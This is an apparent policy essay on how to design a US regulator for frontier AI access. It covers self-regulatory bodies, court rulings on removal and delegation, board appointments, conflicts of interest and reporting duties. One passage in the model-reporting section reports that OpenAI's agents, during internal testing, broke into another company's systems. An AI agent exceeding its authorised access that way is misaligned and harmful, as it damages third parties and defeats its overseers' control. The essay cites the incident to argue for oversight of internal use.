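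The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's powers to investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions, because the Authority could use them without the FTC's agreement. The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but the court thought that was too late. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the enforcement powers in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the Authority lacks "the final say" over rules or enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the powers in 2024, but has to reconsider its decision.

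Both sides of the dispute have turned to the Supreme Court, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Court's most relevant recent ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the FCC kept the final decision. The Fifth Circuit found that this ruling did not help the horse-racing Authority, because the Authority acted on its own in enforcement.

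FINRA itself lost a narrower case. It had moved to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, for disobeying an order to stop breaking its rules. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it (Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, *Notice & Comment*). In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for seeking review had run out (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). The judges were unanimous on that point. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) warned that the decision still gave future challengers some useful arguments, but challengers have not succeeded so far. FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review first, and a district court has since dismissed Alpine's broader attack on its authority (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge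 to FINRA Authority*).

For an AI regulator, three consequences seem fairly clear. The supervisor must be able to change any of the SRO's rules simply because it disagrees with the policy. An SRO could test models and audit companies that had agreed to it, but compulsory searches and fines would be open to challenge, at least in the Fifth Circuit, unless an official controlled them from the start. And if an SRO's decision would shut a company out of the market, the supervisor should review it before it takes effect.

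That last requirement need not allow a dangerous model to be released in the meantime. Congress could have the SRO test each covered model and make a recommendation, and prohibit release until the supervisor had approved it. But the review could then become as slow as an agency's, because an official would have to approve every release. Rulemaking could also be slow. The FTC has 60 days to act on a horse-racing rule after publishing it for comment, and a developer might have a new model ready by then. An SRO would need to be able to update its technical tests without seeking approval each time.

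Thomas's plan is legally weaker because it lets only the SRO's own board remove its members. He wants this rule because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But when the Fifth Circuit explained why FINRA's position is stronger than the horse-racing Authority's, it pointed out that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. Thomas's plan gives the supervisor the first of these powers but not the last. A court might accept the plan anyway, given the supervisor's other powers, but anyone challenging the law would have reason to attack the rule that protects the board from the president.

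If the agency must have the last word and the president controls the agency, an SRO is independent of the president only as long as the agency chooses not to use its powers. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons, take public comment and stay within the SRO's field when it edits a rule, and would let courts settle disputes. Those limits would at least make interference visible. They probably leave the agency enough discretion to satisfy the courts, but much tighter limits would start to resemble the horse-racing law of 2020.

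Including governors from industry raises a further legal question. The horse-racing plaintiffs also argued that the law let self-interested people regulate their competitors. The trial court rejected this argument because the plaintiffs had not shown that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating those competitors. On an AI board, a governor from one laboratory would have an obvious interest in delaying another's model. Industry governors should therefore stay out of decisions on individual models, even if they vote on general rules.

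### Would an industry-funded regulator be strict enough?

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with the firms it oversees. Kahn reported that Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, considers its fines too low and thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had this power, although by SLCG's count at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not neutral, but it based its count on public records.

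Graham Steele (2026), in an essay on financial crises and AI self-regulation for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts an SRO as one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The SEC's history supports limiting an SRO's role, since Congress found in 1975 that the SEC, as supervisor, needed more power of its own. Defenders of the SRO can answer that Thomas's supervisor would have such power from the start. Hassabis's body would not, at least during the voluntary phase, when a company could withhold a model from the tests.

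The twenty organisations behind ARI's letter to the Senate would probably not accept that answer, because companies with seats on the board could still help write their own rules, even if an official approved every one. Some on the right also oppose self-regulatory organisations (SROs). The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) noted that the newspaper had published a call a year earlier to abolish SROs as an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". The article still concluded that an SRO might suit AI, which moves faster than federal rulemaking.

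Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification, while start-ups do not. Thomas would address this by making start-ups with frontier models members too, so that they have a vote. That does little for companies that have not yet built such a model but will have to follow the rules when they do.

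Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, do not object to an SRO as such. Two of them held senior AI posts at the NSA and the federal standards institute, and they think a body on FINRA's model could be a reasonable answer if its designers settle five questions first:

- **Independence.** Companies would be paying their own examiners, an arrangement that discredited the credit-rating agencies in 2008. A public majority on the board helps, but its members' interests can change over time.
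- **National security.** No FINRA inspection ever produced information that was itself a security asset. An AI regulator would hold such findings about every leading laboratory, which would make it a prime target for spies.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not trust an American body that the industry pays for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent.** Evaluators today see what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time. Most of the people who can do the testing work for the companies.
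- **Measurement.** There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate issued on one day says little about a system that changes the next.

Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that FINRA-style proposals tend to combine. Funders outside the industry would pay to define what counts as "safe", and the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND and the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, would carry out the evaluations. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement that tied its funding to access, including to models it used only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

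This goes further than Thomas's levy, which protects the budget but leaves the companies with votes on the standards. It is also less complete, because Nguyen and colleagues do not identify who would supply the neutral money, or who would act if an evaluation went badly and the developer wanted to release the model anyway. Their advice on measurement is hard to reconcile with strict regulation. They would have the new body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model, and admit that early results deserve only provisional confidence. That admission is honest, but a regulator will struggle to defend a refusal based on evidence its own charter describes as provisional. It could more easily justify a temporary restriction while it did further tests.

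The espionage risk applies to any body that holds the models or their test results, including a government agency. It is a reason to keep the most sensitive material in few places. Nguyen and colleagues would also set the rules for classified findings before any arrive.

### Competing private regulators

An SRO has a monopoly, but some proposals would license several competing private regulators instead. The Cato Institute article favours a network of specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the threshold for a frontier model and the minimum tests, and the private bodies would test and audit. An agency would either impose fines, suspensions and exclusions from the market itself or promptly review them before they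 took effect. This division follows the court rulings closely. But a general-purpose model would need clearance from every body whose subject it touched, and each additional clearance would add another chance of holding back a safe model by mistake.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed a more radical version. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Every AI developer must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but may switch. The regulators choose their own methods and compete to find cheaper and better ones. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

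Hadfield returned to the idea in 2026 in an article also called *Regulatory Markets*, which identifies a technical and a democratic limit of existing approaches. The technical limit is that statutes, regulations and court rulings are poor tools for controlling AI systems, so almost every government that has tried has turned to standard-setting organisations outside government. The democratic limit is that many of the questions those organisations end up answering are about values, such as whether a hospital or a bank should get a restricted model first. A regulatory market would keep such choices with the government and leave only the methods to private firms.

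The scheme depends on the government being able to see which regulators do well. It can do this for common harms, but much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the models that a careless regulator has approved carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and those of a careful rival carry 0.1%. After ten years the careless regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99<sup>10</sup>), against 99% for the careful one. A government that waited for results could hardly tell them apart. It could learn more by planting dangerous abilities in test models, sending them to each regulator, and counting how many the regulator found. It would need its own skilled testers to do this, though fewer than if it examined every model.

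Competition also encourages developers to seek out the most lenient regulator. If each of five regulators independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model, a developer that can try them one after another has a 41% chance of getting it approved. The government could prevent this by making one regulator's refusal bind the others until an official had reviewed it. Developers would still learn over time which regulator was most lenient and take their next model there.

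Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, suggested a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, would certify developers and so protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This avoids most of the constitutional problems, since no company has to join. But it also removes the threat of those lawsuits for certified developers, which is one of the few existing reasons for caution, so certification would need to require at least as much care as that threat did. A reckless developer could decline to join and accept the legal risk.

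Private verifiers, which check companies against rules that others have written, have more support in Washington than private regulators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills as of 4 December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model's release. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

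### Could a private body choose the users?

These proposals mostly concern whether a developer may release a model, and give little detail on who may use a model that stays restricted. Google's paper, for example, leaves early access for security agencies to the government's programmes and does not discuss how a hospital or a security firm would qualify for access. Whether a private body could lawfully decide such cases depends on how much of the decision it makes itself.

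A private body could almost certainly write the criteria for access. A self-regulatory organization might require its members to verify a customer's identity, credentials and purpose before offering a model with fewer safeguards against use for hacking. The government supervisor would approve the rule and have the power to change it, both of which the appeals courts require, and each developer would apply it to its own customers. A common rule would improve on separate company lists because applicants would know what they had to show.

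Hearing complaints is a little harder. A rejected applicant could ask the SRO to review the developer's refusal, and the SRO's staff could recommend an answer within days. If the developer still refused, the government supervisor should be the one to order it to provide access, because the order would force a company to serve someone against its will.

The legal risk is greatest if the SRO keeps the list itself and nobody may use a restricted model without its permission. FINRA's members join it and vote for some of its governors, but a hospital or an independent security researcher would have no vote on an AI board. Losing access to the best models could put a firm that tests other companies' defences out of business, much as expulsion would have done to Alpine. No court has ruled on a refusal like this. The safest course would be for the SRO to recommend and a public official to decide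 within a short deadline. Urgent withdrawals need not wait for either, because a developer can suspend a customer under its own terms of service and the review can follow.

The companies could also try to set up a common list without a new law, by agreeing to serve only customers that a private body had approved. The nondelegation doctrine would not apply, since nobody would be exercising public power, but competition law would. An agreement among a handful of rivals about whom to refuse can look a lot like a boycott, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the central legal limit on private governance of AI. Thomas would have Congress exempt cooperation on safety. If the exemption covered customer lists, it would need to require that refused customers could appeal to a public body, or the companies could use it to shut out a customer that was also a competitor.

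## Who should appoint and remove its members?

A few people would run the regulator, whatever its legal form, and whoever appointed and removed them would have a good deal of influence over its decisions. The power to remove members matters at least as much as the power to appoint them, because the threat of removal puts pressure on them while they serve.

### Appointment by politicians

In the United States, the president usually nominates a regulator's members and the Senate confirms them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners chosen this way, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The Senate can reject a nominee, but it is a weak check when the president's party controls it.

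Britain gives a similar veto to a committee. The Chancellor of the Exchequer needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. A Chancellor who wanted to dismiss the head over a gloomy forecast would have to persuade a cross-party group of MPs, although the governing party usually has most of the seats on it.

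A legislature can also elect the regulator directly. The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, elects the federal data protection commissioner, who supervises how federal authorities handle personal data. The government proposes a candidate and the members vote without a debate, according to DATUREX's English version of the law, *§ 11 BDSG*. The candidate needs votes from more than half of all members, not just those present, which means at least 316 of 630.

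In practice, the governing parties agree on the appointment before the vote. Moritz Hennemann, a law professor from Freiburg, was elected data protection commissioner unopposed on 25 June 2026, according to ntv's *Bundestag wählt den Juristen Hennemann zum neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2026). Two days earlier, *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (Rath, 2026) had reported that his election was assured. The Christian Democrats wanted him, and their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had agreed to vote for him. The two parties have a majority without the opposition.

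The government thus chose the person who would supervise its ministries. Hennemann had a reputation for favouring business-friendly data protection (Dachwitz, 2026, *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*). But at a press conference within days of taking office, he criticised the government's plans to expand the intelligence services and weaken freedom of information (Dachwitz, 2026, *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“*). One press conference is weak evidence of independence, but the law protected him when he spoke. The statute (German text hosted by GUARDINT) forbids the commissioner to seek or accept instructions, and the government cannot dismiss a commissioner for disagreeing with it.

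Requiring a supermajority to appoint members would give the opposition a say but risk stalemate. Germany's Bundestag needs a two-thirds majority to elect judges to the Federal Constitutional Court. In July 2025 it called off a vote on three candidates because many Christian Democrats refused to support one of them. It filled the seats in September, after that candidate had withdrawn.

When two institutions must agree on an appointment, neither can install an ally alone, but they may fail to agree. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, jointly appoint the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They choose from a shortlist that the European Commission draws up after a public call for candidates. In January 2025 a parliamentary committee preferred Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official, while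 the governments preferred the incumbent, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, whose term had ended the month before. Wiewiórowski stayed on because EU law keeps a supervisor in office until a successor takes over.

Germany appoints the president of its federal audit office in a similar way. Both houses of parliament vote on the government's candidate for a 12-year term, according to a Bundestag overview (2014). The president normally serves through three parliaments, so the politicians who made the choice have often left before the term ends.

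Finally, the law can reserve or limit seats. No more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to the same party. At least one governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must have experience of community banking. A law on AI access could reserve one seat each for a specialist in computer security, a biologist and someone who has run a hospital's or a utility's defences, so that the board has expertise in the risks it judges. But a member who holds a seat for hospitals may come to act as the hospitals' representative, and a limit on one party's seats does not guarantee any to the other. When President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC in March 2025, the rule did not oblige him to replace them.

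### Members chosen by lot

Selection by lot takes the choice away from politicians. Lobbyists cannot cultivate members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be, and members who serve once have no reappointment to worry about. *EPFL AI Center's Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence (2026)* describes a recent trial in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers, from a technical university in Lausanne and the University of Geneva, proceeded as follows:

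1. They wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI.
2. Of those who answered, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days.
3. A weighted draw picked 40 of the volunteers. It raised or lowered each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.
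4. The 40 met over two weekends in November 2025. They heard experts and politicians, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and wrote 20 proposals.

Only about 2.5% of the people invited were both willing and available, and they were not typical. People who placed themselves clearly on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered the questionnaire but 6.8% of the volunteers. The weighted draw raised their share to 8.1%, but it could not correct for characteristics the organisers did not use as targets, such as interest in the subject.

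The participants asked for a federal AI office and an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow good practice. In an exit survey, they rated the organisers' neutrality highly and reported a more favourable view of AI than before. That shift may reflect better information, but an AI research centre had organised the event and its professor had given the introductory talk. A regulator that wanted the public to trust such a panel should have someone other than an AI research centre run it.

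Small panels easily miss minorities. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a simple random draw of 12 people will include none of its members 28% of the time (0.9<sup>12</sup>). With 40 people, the figure is 1.5%.

The Swiss assembly set general priorities, which ordinary citizens can do well in four days. It did not judge whether a particular security firm should get access to a given model. Citizens chosen by lot could advise an access regulator on value judgments, such as whether hospitals should get access before banks. They could also question nominees in public before the legislature votes. They would be much less suited to deciding hundreds of applications.

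Others want assemblies with a larger or more lasting role. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain set up a permanent one. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. They argue that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each laboratory would prefer to slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. They think this trust requires a witness everyone believes, and that evaluators cannot fill that role when laboratories engage them and they apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds. This is a good argument for outside witnesses, but it is less clear that rival governments would believe randomly chosen citizens, who would depend on experts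 to understand the evidence.

| Method | Example | Who can block a choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive nominates, legislature consents | Federal Trade Commission | Senate | Weak if one party controls both |
| Legislature elects | German data protection commissioner | Majority of all members | The governing coalition can decide alone |
| Two institutions agree | European Data Protection Supervisor | Either institution | Stalemate |
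| Seats reserved or limited | FTC's limit of three members per party | Depends on who appoints | Members may represent their party or field |
| Selection by lot | Swiss citizens' assembly | Nobody | Few accept, and members lack expertise |

### What the US Constitution rules out

Congress could not copy the German method. In 1974 it created the Federal Election Commission and let its own leaders appoint four of the six voting members. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Under the Constitution, the president appoints senior officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers, but it may not appoint any officer itself. The Court reasoned that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law, such as by making binding rules or suing to enforce them,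 is an officer. People whom Congress appoints may only investigate and inform, as its own committees do. A panel chosen by lot would also have to be advisory, unless the president, a court or the head of a department formally appointed its members.

*Buckley* left Congress free to protect members from removal once the president had appointed them. The US Supreme Court changed that on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case began when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the FTC's two Democrats. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and wrote that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court had upheld this rule for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

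The Court voted six to three to overrule what was left of that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. He identified three executive powers that the FTC has: it makes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides their cases itself, and sues in the government's name. A regulator of access to AI models would probably need all three, because it would write criteria, decide on individual models or users, and seek penalties from companies that disobeyed.

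Roberts also argued that voters know whom to blame when one elected person is responsible, and that an agency protected from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress. The point about blame has some force for AI, since a president who allowed access to a disastrous model could not blame a commission. But voters can only blame a president for decisions they know about, and many decisions on access were secret in 2026.

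Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise. She predicted that "chaos will follow" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The same day, the justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and that the law protecting governors from dismissal without cause is constitutional. The majority relied on the history of the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were also largely free of presidential control.

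The majority also said that "for cause" protection requires the president to tell a governor what the evidence is, how to respond and by when. A court can then consider whether the charge shows real unfitness for the job or is an excuse to bring in someone "more congenial". The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook would be enough to remove her, and Trump may try again with the proper procedure.

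### What staggered terms can do

Legislatures often stagger members' terms so that no president or government can replace a whole board at once. If terms end at regular intervals and everyone serves in full, the number of seats a president fills is

seats filled = number of members × years in office ÷ length of term.

With seven members on seven-year terms, one seat falls vacant every year. A president fills four seats in a four-year term, reaching a majority only in the fourth year. The Federal Reserve also has seven governors, but their terms last 14 years, so a seat falls vacant every two years and a president fills only two in four years. A president who serves eight years still fills four Fed seats.

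| Seven-member board | One vacancy every | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-year terms | 12 months | 4 | All 7, one of them twice |
| 10-year terms | 17 months | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 14-year terms | 24 months | 2 | 4 |
| Any term, removal at will | Whenever the president chooses | Up to 7 | Up to 7 |

Ten-year terms would be long enough to prevent a one-term president from appointing a majority. But AI changes so fast that a member who was an expert in 2027 might know little about the systems of 2037.

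When members leave early, presidents get extra seats to fill. The usual remedy is to appoint a replacement only for the rest of the old term, which preserves the schedule of staggered terms. Cook, for example, first joined the Federal Reserve in 2022 to complete the last two years of another governor's term. Germany's data protection commissioner has no colleagues with staggered terms, so the successor to a commissioner who leaves early starts a new term. Hennemann's predecessor was elected for five years in May 2024 (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten*) but left after little more than two.

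If a president can remove members at will, staggered terms do not limit how many the president can replace, as the table's last row shows. A president who inherits a hostile seven-member board could dismiss all seven on the first day. In *Cook*, the majority observed that without protection from removal, the end date of a term sets only the maximum time an official can serve, not a minimum. Staggered terms would then spread out replacements only if the president chose to leave members in place.

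### What protection is still possible?

Congress is unlikely to win an exception like the Federal Reserve's for an AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for precedents from the country's founding era, and none is obvious for controlling access to a dangerous technology. Congress could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote, the majority declined to endorse giving it new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

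A more promising approach is to protect the people who test models from dismissal, but not the official who decides whether to allow access. In *Slaughter* the Court repeated *Buckley*'s distinction between enforcing the law and work "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore try to protect the members of a board that tested models, published its findings and recommended whether to allow access. An official whom the president could dismiss would make the decision. The president could still overrule the board, but only by having that official reject a public recommendation. If the board could force developers to hand over their models, or if its findings took effect automatically, a court might well decide that it was exercising executive power.

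Members of an appeals tribunal might also be protected from removal. The Court left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. A similar court could hear complaints from companies and users refused access to a model. But the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why such judges should be treated differently, since the majority counts agency rulings as an exercise of executive power.

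Rules of procedure can protect a board indirectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate consent, quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose at most four of seven members may come from one party and every decision needs five votes. The president's party could not act alone, even if the president dismissed the other three members, because only four would remain. The president would need at least one member from outside the party, whom the Senate would have to confirm.

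A president could get round this by finding a sympathetic independent. The rule would also let three members block a refusal that the other four thought urgent. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Congress could require five votes for general criteria and permanent refusals, but allow fewer members to order a short suspension.

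One advantage of a board over a single head is that the president would normally need the Senate to replace its members, even if they had no protection from removal. When a president dismisses the head of an agency, federal law often allows an acting replacement whom the Senate has not confirmed for that post. It does not allow this for members of a board that runs an agency outside the departments.

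It is uncertain whether Congress could protect the regulator's staff from dismissal by the president. The Court has twice let Congress limit the removal of certain lower-ranking officers appointed by a head of department, but it did not rule on such officers in *Slaughter*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. That could include the engineers who run an AI regulator's tests. Protecting the board would be of limited use if the president could dismiss the people who supplied its evidence.

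Congress also has to consider that a court may strike down any protection from removal it writes into the law. In earlier cases, the Supreme Court deleted the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place. Paul, Weiss noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it expected this. Legislators who would accept a powerful AI regulator only if it were independent could end up giving its power to the president. To avoid that, the statute could end the regulator's power to refuse access, or limit it to short suspensions, if its members lose their protection.

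These limits apply only to the federal government. California's privacy agency has a five-member board, with two members appointed by the governor, one by the attorney general, and one by each house of the legislature. A state could set up an AI board in the same way and protect its members from removal if the state's constitution allowed it. Congress could override the state's rules on AI, however.

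European data protection law takes almost the opposite position from *Slaughter*, in which accountability runs through the president. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments supervise the authorities that oversee data protection in the private sector, because those authorities had to be completely independent (Bayerischer Landtag, *Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung zur Änderung des Bayerischen Datenschutzgesetzes und anderer Rechtsvorschriften*, 2011). Germany later moved oversight of the federal commissioner from the interior ministry to the Bundestag. Aden, a professor in Berlin who advised a parliamentary committee on the change, thought it strengthened the commissioner's democratic legitimacy. On this view, an official can be accountable to parliament without being under the government's control.

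### Qualifications and conflicts of interest

A statute can narrow the choice of members by requiring particular skills. Germany's data protection commissioner, for example, must be at least 35 and have qualifications and experience in data protection. A general phrase such as "expertise in AI" would admit almost anyone whose work had related to AI. Congress could instead require at least two members to have tested or secured advanced AI systems, and others to have experience in public health, critical infrastructure or administrative law.

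Many candidates with those skills will have worked for a frontier developer, as the administration's first choice to lead CAISI had. A reasonable rule would keep members out of cases involving a former employer for their first two or three years. Without any rule, members could judge models they had helped to build, but a lifetime ban on former employees would exclude much of the available talent.

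A stricter rule should apply to shares, requiring members to sell their holdings in all AI developers, and in chip makers and cloud companies that depend on them, before they take office. Otherwise, a member could profit from a case in which the laboratory whose shares they own was not a party. If a member holds $5 million of shares in one laboratory, and the board's refusal of a rival's model raises their price by 2%, the member gains $100,000.

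The board could also be unable to make decisions if too many members had recently worked for the same developer. If three of seven members had to stay out of cases involving their former employer, only four could vote on its models, too few if decisions required five votes. The law could prevent this by allowing no more than one recent employee of any developer on the board.

A member's next job can also create a conflict of interest. For a year after they leave, California bars members of its privacy board from working for any business the agency took enforcement action against during their time there. For AI that might be too short, and it would not cover a company that the board had treated kindly. A ban on joining any developer whose models the member had judged would cover both kinds of company, but few qualified people would accept the job without good pay during the ban. The possibility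 of reappointment creates a similar problem with politicians. Germany's commissioner may serve a second five-year term, as the Bundestag's research service noted, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the government that proposes candidates. A single, longer term would remove that reason.

Security clearances could give the executive a hidden veto over members. Members would need to see classified evidence, and in the United States the executive branch decides who gets a clearance. It could exclude a member from the most important cases by delaying or withdrawing one. Congress could grant members access by virtue of their office, as judges have, but a president might contest that.

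### Empty seats and tied votes

The Federal Election Commission, which Congress rebuilt after *Buckley*, shows how a balanced board can fail. It has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act, so it can deadlock three to three. Vacancies also left it without a quorum in 2019 and again in 2025. An odd number of members makes ties less likely, though a single vacancy makes the number even again.

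Letting members stay until a successor arrives keeps the board working, as it did for the European Data Protection Supervisor. But it also gives the appointing institutions less reason to agree on a replacement, especially whichever side prefers the incumbent. Limiting the extra time to about a year would give them time to negotiate without letting a member stay indefinitely.

Neither device helps if a president creates the vacancies. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) warned companies to expect delays where removals leave an agency without a quorum. If the law allowed every release while the board could not meet, a president could help a favoured company by dismissing enough members. If it blocked every release, the same dismissals would hurt all developers with a release pending. The rule suggested earlier for missed deadlines,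 that a delay holds up only releases that can't be undone, would reduce both dangers.

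## By what criteria and procedure should it decide?

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and a group of hospitals wants to use it to check the hospitals' systems. The developer needs permission to offer the model, and the hospitals need permission to use it. A regulator should treat these as separate applications, because the first depends mainly on what the model can do and the second on who will use it.

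The United States already has a two-part procedure of this kind for dangerous germs. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it may hold materials like the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus, and each person who handles them needs individual approval. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the programme. For 2024, the programme reported 230 registered organisations and 8,902 active security assessments of individuals. The comparison with AI is loose, because thousands of people can use a hosted model at once, while a vial stays in one freezer. But the model's developer can also watch what users do and cut them off within minutes.

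### Reporting the model

The developer's first duty is to tell the regulator about the model, and legislators have to decide when that duty begins. If it began at release, the regulator would learn of the model too late to prevent some accidents. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies will be the first to use the most advanced systems, and will do so internally. OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they broke into another company's systems in 2026. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies the victim as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and adds that OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

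Federal regulations on germs require a certificate to possess, use or transfer a select agent (eCFR, *Registration and related security risk assessments*). A laboratory therefore needs permission even if the material never leaves the building. A law on AI could likewise require a developer to register before its staff use a dangerous model.

But developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Similarly, a hospital laboratory without a certificate may find anthrax in a patient's sample. The eCFR rules exempt such laboratories on condition that they report the most dangerous agents immediately, guard the sample against theft, and normally destroy or transfer it within seven days. The regulator could require a developer whose tests reveal a dangerous capability to report it within a day and restrict access to the weights. The developer could then continue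 testing under a temporary permission while it applied for a full one.

The regulator could register a laboratory and set standing conditions on who can access the weights, which networks the model can connect to, and how long the company keeps its logs. It could not approve every internal experiment, since a large laboratory may run thousands. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and greater visibility into internal use. Standing conditions would provide much of that without stopping safety research, some of which needs dangerous models.

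Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, would go further and require a developer to make its case for safety before development begins. That would catch a dangerous model earliest, but the regulator would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no model to test yet. Requiring developers to notify the regulator before a very large training run seems easier to justify than requiring them to get its approval.

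### What the tests can show

The regulator next has to place the model in a tier. Suppose the law has three: models that anyone may use, models for approved users only, and models that may not leave the developer. Success in a test of hacking ability is good evidence that a model belongs above the lowest tier, but failure is much weaker evidence that it belongs in the lowest. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of them will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), yet an attacker who ran it a hundred times would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

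Even when a model succeeds in a test, a small number of attempts leaves its true success rate uncertain. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

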